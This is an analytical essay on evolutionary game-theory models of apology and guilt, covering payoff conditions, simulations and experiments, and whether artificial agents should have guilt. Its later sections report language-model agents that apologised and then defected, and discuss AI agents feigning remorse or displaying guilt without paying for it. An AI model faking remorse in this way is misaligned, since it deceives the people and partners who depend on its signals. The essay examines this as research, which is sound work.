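So cost alone can make an apology seem more sincere, but its effect on forgiveness is less clear. In a follow-up where the harm was plainly accidental, a costly apology still seemed more sincere but didn't make people significantly more willing to forgive. Ohtsubo and Higuchi later failed to replicate that pattern in *Apology Cost Is More Strongly Associated With Perceived Sincerity Than Forgiveness*, although cost was still more strongly linked to sincerity than to forgiveness. In the evolutionary models, by contrast, a payment automatically leads to forgiveness.

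Fischbacher and Utikal (2010), in *On the Acceptance of Apologies*, tested how intent affects the response to an apology. Their players could cooperate only by answering an easy quiz question correctly, so a wrong answer might be deliberate or an honest error. The offender could send a message, and the victim could then pay to reduce the offender's earnings. Victims punished 48 per cent of offenders who apologised and 65 per cent of those who stayed silent. In a version without the quiz, where every offence was deliberate, victims punished apologisers more often than silent offenders, at 71 per cent compared with 57 per cent.

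Charging offenders 5 points to send a message didn't make their apologies more credible. This is a weak test of the threshold in the models, because the charge was far below c, the 40 points an offender saved by not cooperating. But free apologies worked, which the models don't predict. One likely reason is that partners in the experiment never met again, so nobody could repeatedly cheat and apologise to the same victim. Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that apologies promote cooperation only when they cost enough. The experiment supports their view that an apology helps a victim judge intent, but not their claim about cost.

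In a field experiment, Abeler and colleagues found that a firm got much better results by apologising to unhappy customers, which cost it nothing, than by offering them money as compensation.

### Is an expensive apology a sincere one?

Han, Martinez-Vaquero and their co-authors call an apology sincere when the apologiser pays enough. This definition is flawed because it also counts the serial apologiser as sincere, which at γ = 2 pays the same amount as an honest player who made a mistake, even though it is about to defect again. The large payment makes repeatedly defecting and apologising unprofitable, so serial apologisers become rare, but it doesn't distinguish them from honest players. The victim in these models infers nothing from the payment and forgives anyone who makes it.

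The threshold is easier to understand as restitution. A cheated cooperator has spent c and received nothing, so a payment above c leaves it better off than if the round had never happened. That is a good reason to continue an agreement, whatever the offender feels. A sincere apology, as people ordinarily use the term, expresses real regret and usually an intention to do better. Because people differ in wealth, a sincere person may be unable to pay while an insincere one pays easily. The models don't capture this because every player faces the same costs.

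Making apologies costly has another drawback. O'Connor (2019), in *Methods, Models, and the Evolution of Moral Psychology*, notes that a cost high enough to keep out fakers also hurts honest apologisers, which can stop apology from evolving. If victims have even slightly reliable evidence of remorse, a much lower cost is enough. People seem to want both remorse and repair. Szanton, Kodipady and colleagues (2025) suggest that offenders can avoid seeming concerned only with their reputation by both expressing remorse and making concrete reparation.

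Han's group has since studied how AI agents act after an apology. *From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2026) told pairs of language models how a round of the prisoner's dilemma had ended, let them apologise, and asked for their next move. In one condition, two copies of Mistral Large 3 apologised to each other in all 30 trials that followed one-sided defection, and then both defected every time. In a second experiment, the agents could add compensation to an apology. After one-sided defection, compensated apologies led to mutual cooperation for GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not for Claude Opus 4.8 or Mistral. The compensation was hypothetical and the game ended after the next move, so these agents had much less reason to honour an apology than players in a long agreement.

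## Can guilt evolve, and what would that mean for artificial agents?

In Han's models, an apology compensates the victim. Guilt lowers the guilty player's payoff without benefiting the victim, so it is harder to see how it could spread. In *Guilt for Non-Humans*, Pereira, Han and colleagues predicted that it would spread anyway, because others would forgive guilty players more readily, which would make up for the lost payoff. Pereira, Lenaerts and colleagues (2017) then modelled guilt in *Social Manifestation of Guilt Leads to Stable Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* and found that only one kind succeeds.

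Each player keeps a count of its wrongdoings, starting at zero. When the count reaches the player's threshold G, the player feels guilty and incurs the guilt cost κ, which lowers the count by one. The player may also switch from defecting to cooperating. Pereira and colleagues took the idea of a count and a threshold from an earlier design for battlefield robots, in which enough accumulated guilt stops a robot from using lethal force.

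Their main analysis uses only the two extremes, players who feel guilty after a single defection and players who never do. That gives four distinct strategies:

- The cooperator always cooperates.
- The guiltless defector always defects and never pays.
- The guilty defector always defects, and pays κ each time it feels guilty.
- The reformer defects in the first round, pays κ if it feels guilty, and then cooperates for the rest of the match.

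Players in this game don't make mistakes, so the reformer's opening defection is deliberate. That is a strange way to model a conscience, since much of the point of guilt is that expecting to feel it makes people behave better in the first place.

### Guilt towards the right partner

In the first version of the model, players feel guilty about every defection, whatever the partner does. With b = 2, c = 1 and ten rounds, a reformer who meets a guiltless defector loses κ and then 1 in each of the nine remaining rounds, while the defector gains 18. Two reformers gain only 9 − κ each. Guiltless defectors therefore do better against both kinds of partner and win at any value of κ.

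In the second version, players feel guilty only if the partner cooperated or showed guilt about its own defection. A reformer who meets a guiltless defector now feels nothing and keeps defecting. Over a match of Ω rounds, the player in each row earns:

| | Against reformer | Against guilty defector | Against guiltless defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reformer** | (Ω − 1)(b − c) − κ | −κ − (Ω − 1)c | 0 |
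| **Guilty defector** | (Ω − 1)b − Ωκ | −Ωκ | 0 |
| **Guiltless defector** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Reformers are risk-dominant against guiltless defectors when their payoff with each other is above zero, or

κ < (Ω − 1)(b − c).

Against guilty defectors the condition is

[(Ω − 1)(b − c) − κ] + [−κ − (Ω − 1)c] > [(Ω − 1)b − Ωκ] − Ωκ, or κ > c.

So the payoff a player loses to guilt can't exceed what two reformers gain from cooperating after the first round, and it can't be so small that the player treats it as a fee for defecting. The lower limit is c, even though nobody receives what the guilty player loses, whereas compensation for an apology would have to exceed 2c if nobody received it. The difference arises because two guilty defectors both keep losing κ when they meet, while two serial apologisers owe each other nothing.

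### Why the range shrinks

With b = 2, c = 1 and ten rounds, the two conditions allow any κ between 1 and 9. But when Pereira and colleagues put all the strategies together, with 100 players and β = 1, reformers were the most common strategy only from about 1.0 to 1.5. Three of their results show the pattern:

| Guilt cost κ | Reformers | Guiltless defectors | Guilty defectors | Cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
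| **0.5** | 15% | 72% | 14% | 0% |
| **1.1** | 67% | 30% | 0% | 4% |
| **10** | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Neither condition accounts for cooperators, which can outcompete reformers. A reformer gains c over a cooperator by defecting once, then incurs the guilt cost κ, so cooperators earn more than reformers if κ is above c. But reformers beat guilty defectors only if κ is above c, so no guilt cost lets them beat both. In the extended version of the model in *The evolutionary advantage of guilt* (Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han, 2025), cooperators replace the reformers, and guiltless defectors then replace the cooperators.

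When κ is just above c, this hardly matters. At κ = 1.1, a lone cooperator has a probability of about 0.016 of taking over a population of reformers, compared with 0.01 for a neutral mutant. At κ = 4, well inside the range from 1 to 9, the probability is about 0.26, and the same method of calculation shows reformers holding the population only about a tenth of the time. They still beat guiltless defectors in a direct contest, but they seldom hold the population long enough for that to matter. Longer matches help because they spread the single loss over more rounds.

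The set-up of the 2017 model also happens to make guilt look less successful. The model includes a fifth strategy, a cooperator who would feel guilty if it defected but never does. It plays exactly like the ordinary cooperator, so mutation produces unconditional cooperators twice as often as it would with only one of these strategies. If one were removed, the population would consist of reformers about 80 per cent of the time at κ = 1.1, instead of 67 per cent.

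Pereira and colleagues also tried higher thresholds, at which a reformer defects G + 1 times before its guilt sets in. This can help reformers because each gains (G + 1)c over a cooperator before guilt subtracts κ from its payoff. At G = 1, a reformer therefore beats both cooperators and guilty defectors for any κ between c and 2c. But two reformers cooperate less with each other as the threshold rises, in eight rounds out of ten at G = 1 and only four at G = 5. The best threshold for cooperation is therefore the lowest one at which reformers do nearly as well as they can.

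The omission of tit-for-tat is more serious. Over ten rounds, two tit-for-tat players earn 10 each. If a reformer keeps cooperating once it has switched, tit-for-tat earns 9 against it, while the reformer earns 9 − κ against either tit-for-tat or another reformer. Tit-for-tat would therefore beat reformers whatever the guilt cost κ. Tit-for-tat is known to handle mistakes badly, and guilt might well do better there, but neither this model nor its 2025 successor includes mistakes.

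### Guilt between neighbours

To feel guilty only towards partners who deserve it, a player has to find out how each partner feels. The 2017 model deducted nothing from the player's payoff for this, whereas Cimpeanu and colleagues deduct a social cost, σ, and let both kinds of guilt, social and non-social, compete in the same population. Their six strategies are the cooperator, the guiltless defector, and social and non-social versions of the guilty defector and the reformer. The social versions incur σ and feel guilty only towards a partner who deserves it, while the non-social versions avoid σ and feel guilty regardless of how the partner feels.

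Social reformers are risk-dominant against guiltless defectors when

κ + (Ω + 1)σ < (Ω − 1)(b − c).

The multiplier on σ is large because a social reformer loses σ in every round it spends watching a guiltless defector. With b = 2, c = 1, ten rounds and κ = 1.1, σ has to stay below about 0.72. Even then, non-social reformers can replace social ones because they don't lose σ, and guiltless defectors then exploit the non-social reformers. Cimpeanu and colleagues found that in a well-mixed population, where everyone plays everyone, non-social guilt never spread, while social guilt succeeded only if σ was small and did best with κ close to c.

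The results changed when players interacted only with their neighbours. On a square lattice of 900 players with four neighbours each, at b = 2 and σ of 0 or 0.1, social reformers dominated for κ from about 1 to 8. This is close to the range predicted by the pairwise conditions. Cooperators on a lattice can form clusters that protect them from defectors, which weakens the step in the cycle that had kept the reformers from dominating. Some non-social reformers also survived at intermediate guilt costs.

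Cimpeanu and colleagues then used scale-free networks of 1,000 players, in which a few hubs have many connections and the average player has four. At b = 2 the results resembled those on the lattice. At b = 4 cooperation was higher than on the lattice over a wide range of costs, mainly because non-social guilt became common. This is surprising because defectors easily exploit non-social guilt elsewhere.

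Some of the improvement has little to do with guilt, since at b = 4 plain cooperators took over the lattice for many values of κ and σ. The well-mixed and network models also differ in more than who meets whom. The well-mixed calculation follows rare mutants over the very long run and uses average payoffs. The network simulations start with equal shares of all six strategies, proceed by copying, and add up each player's payoffs from all its neighbours, which makes selection stronger at the same β. Simulating a well-mixed population in the same way would be useful.

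### When guilt can be faked

Rosenstock and O'Connor (2018), in *When It's Good to Feel Bad*, start from a case the other two models leave out, where cooperative players sometimes defect by mistake. Their guilt-prone player apologises for its own mistakes. It cooperates until its partner defects, then defects for the rest of the match unless the partner apologises. The faker apologises repeatedly, but its apology convinces the partner only with probability p.

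Their payoffs are those of the donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, plus 1 for each player in every round, so their costs are on the same scale as κ. They simulated very large populations in which strategies grow when they earn more than average. In their main simulations, with matches averaging 20 rounds and a 1 per cent mistake rate, every population ended up either entirely guilt-prone or entirely defecting. They measured how many of 10,000 random starting mixtures led to guilt.

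When a fake apology had a 0.95 chance of succeeding (p = 0.95), the largest number of mixtures led to guilt if an apology cost 0.4. At p = 0.9 the best cost was 0.2, and at lower values of p, any cost made guilt less likely to evolve. Both costs are far below the minimum of 1 in the 2017 model. A faker at p = 0.95 has only about a one in three chance of getting away with 20 apologies in a row, and a single failure ends its partner's cooperation for good. In the 2017 model guilty defectors never get caught, so only the cost can deter them.

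The two measures of success differ, so the numbers aren't exactly comparable, but they fit O'Connor's point that apologies can be less costly when others can recognise remorse. Rosenstock and O'Connor note that people put some trust in signs of guilt, although guilt has no standard facial expression or posture and can therefore be faked. In their model, guilt-prone players both apologise and forgive those who apologise. The strategy needs both habits, but the model doesn't explain how they became linked.

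### Guilt in people

The reformer's switch to cooperation has some experimental support. Cimpeanu and colleagues report that when Ketelaar and Au induced guilt in people playing an iterated prisoner's dilemma, those who had been uncooperative then cooperated more. The experiment tests how guilt affects people once they feel it, but not whether guilt that depends on the partner would outlast guilt that doesn't.

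*New study across 20 countries suggests guilt, not shame, motivates generosity* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study in which people were more generous when they knew how their choices would harm others. According to AlphaGalileo's *Guilt makes us more prosocial*, they often avoided guilt by deliberately not finding out. A player in the model can't do this because its guilt count goes up automatically. If it could, it would play like a guiltless defector.

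The count is also crude because every wrongdoing adds exactly one, however much harm it does. *Human neurocomputational mechanisms of guilt-driven and shame-driven altruistic behavior* (2025) reports an experiment in which the amount of harm affected people's guilt more than their shame, while responsibility had more effect on shame.

### Should artificial agents have it?

In their 2021 survey, Pereira and colleagues suggest that designers could give guilt to future artificial moral agents, to align their behaviour with human expectations and improve cooperation. In Science News' *Can AI ‘feel’ guilt?*, Cimpeanu says people may find it easier to trust an agent that seems to think as they do. He also expects that the functional side of emotions could emerge on its own among AIs that can modify their own programs. The simulations provide no evidence for this, because they begin with guilty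 players already present.

A developer who controls every agent can program them all to cooperate and has no use for guilt. The models become relevant when agents with different owners deal with each other repeatedly. An agent that then punishes itself whatever its partner does is easy to exploit, at least if any agent can meet any other. I think this is the most useful practical result in the guilt papers.

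Many people will object that a counter and a deduction from a score are not guilt. In *Software sans Emotions but with Ethical Discernment*, Pereira gives the functionalist reply that mental states are like programs, which can run on physically different machines. Even if that is right, something that plays a small part of guilt's role isn't necessarily guilt. Human guilt also deters people from doing harm and makes them want to repair it, whereas the reformer defects first every time and gives its victim nothing except later cooperation.

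Rosenstock and O'Connor avoid the problem by making a weaker claim. They accept that a creature can behave in these ways without feeling anything, but argue that because guilt is known to cause such behaviour in humans, conditions that favour the behaviour also favour guilt in humans. The inference doesn't extend to machines, which may produce the same behaviour in some other way. An engineer who only wants the behaviour can ignore the dispute, but should then be careful about telling users that the machine feels guilty.

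Making guilt visible to a partner is a harder problem. *Guilt for Non-Humans* relies on the handicap principle, which holds that a signal is reliable if it is costly to send. In the 2017 model, partners always see that a guilty player has incurred the cost κ. But when an artificial agent reports that it has docked its own score, its partner sees only the report. Rosenstock asks in Science News what would count as a verifiable cost for an AI, other than real money, and points out that saying sorry is basically free for a chatbot. A misaligned AI could feign remorse and then offend again. The Mistral agents apologised to each other and then defected, which shows that an apology can be a poor guide to what an agent does next.

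The best reply is to make the payment real, for example by having the agent's owner lodge a deposit that a third party can take. This could work, and would meet the condition on κ if the loss were above c. But it would be closer to the enforceable agreements in the earlier models than to guilt, and someone would have to run the deposit scheme. The alternative, following Rosenstock and O'Connor, is to detect fakes better, perhaps by inspecting the agent's internal workings.

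The evolutionary method also may not apply to artificial agents at all, since simulated players copy whoever earns more, while developers design and train artificial agents. One answer is that the two processes aren't so different, because developers copy successful products and customers drop unsuccessful ones. Pereira and colleagues offer another answer by studying agents that revise their strategies by imagining how an alternative would have turned out, instead of copying others. A small proportion of these agents was enough to raise cooperation significantly in a stag hunt, a game in which cooperating is worthwhile only if enough others do it too. But they found little effect in problems that don't require coordination, such as the prisoner's dilemma.

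Guilt could bridge this gap. If an agent learns from its own rewards and loses κ whenever it defects against a partner who cooperates, then with κ above c it earns more by cooperating with a cooperator (b − c) than by defecting (b − κ). Against a guiltless defector, defecting is still better. The penalty turns the prisoner's dilemma into a two-player stag hunt, where an agent that reasons about alternatives has a reason to cooperate with anyone likely to do the same. This does not require imitation, and an agent that learns to cooperate in this way need never incur the penalty.

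That argument depends on the penalty staying in place. An owner who cares only about earnings would do better with an agent that displayed guilt but incurred no penalty. With b = 2 and ten rounds, such an agent would earn 18 from every reformer it met.
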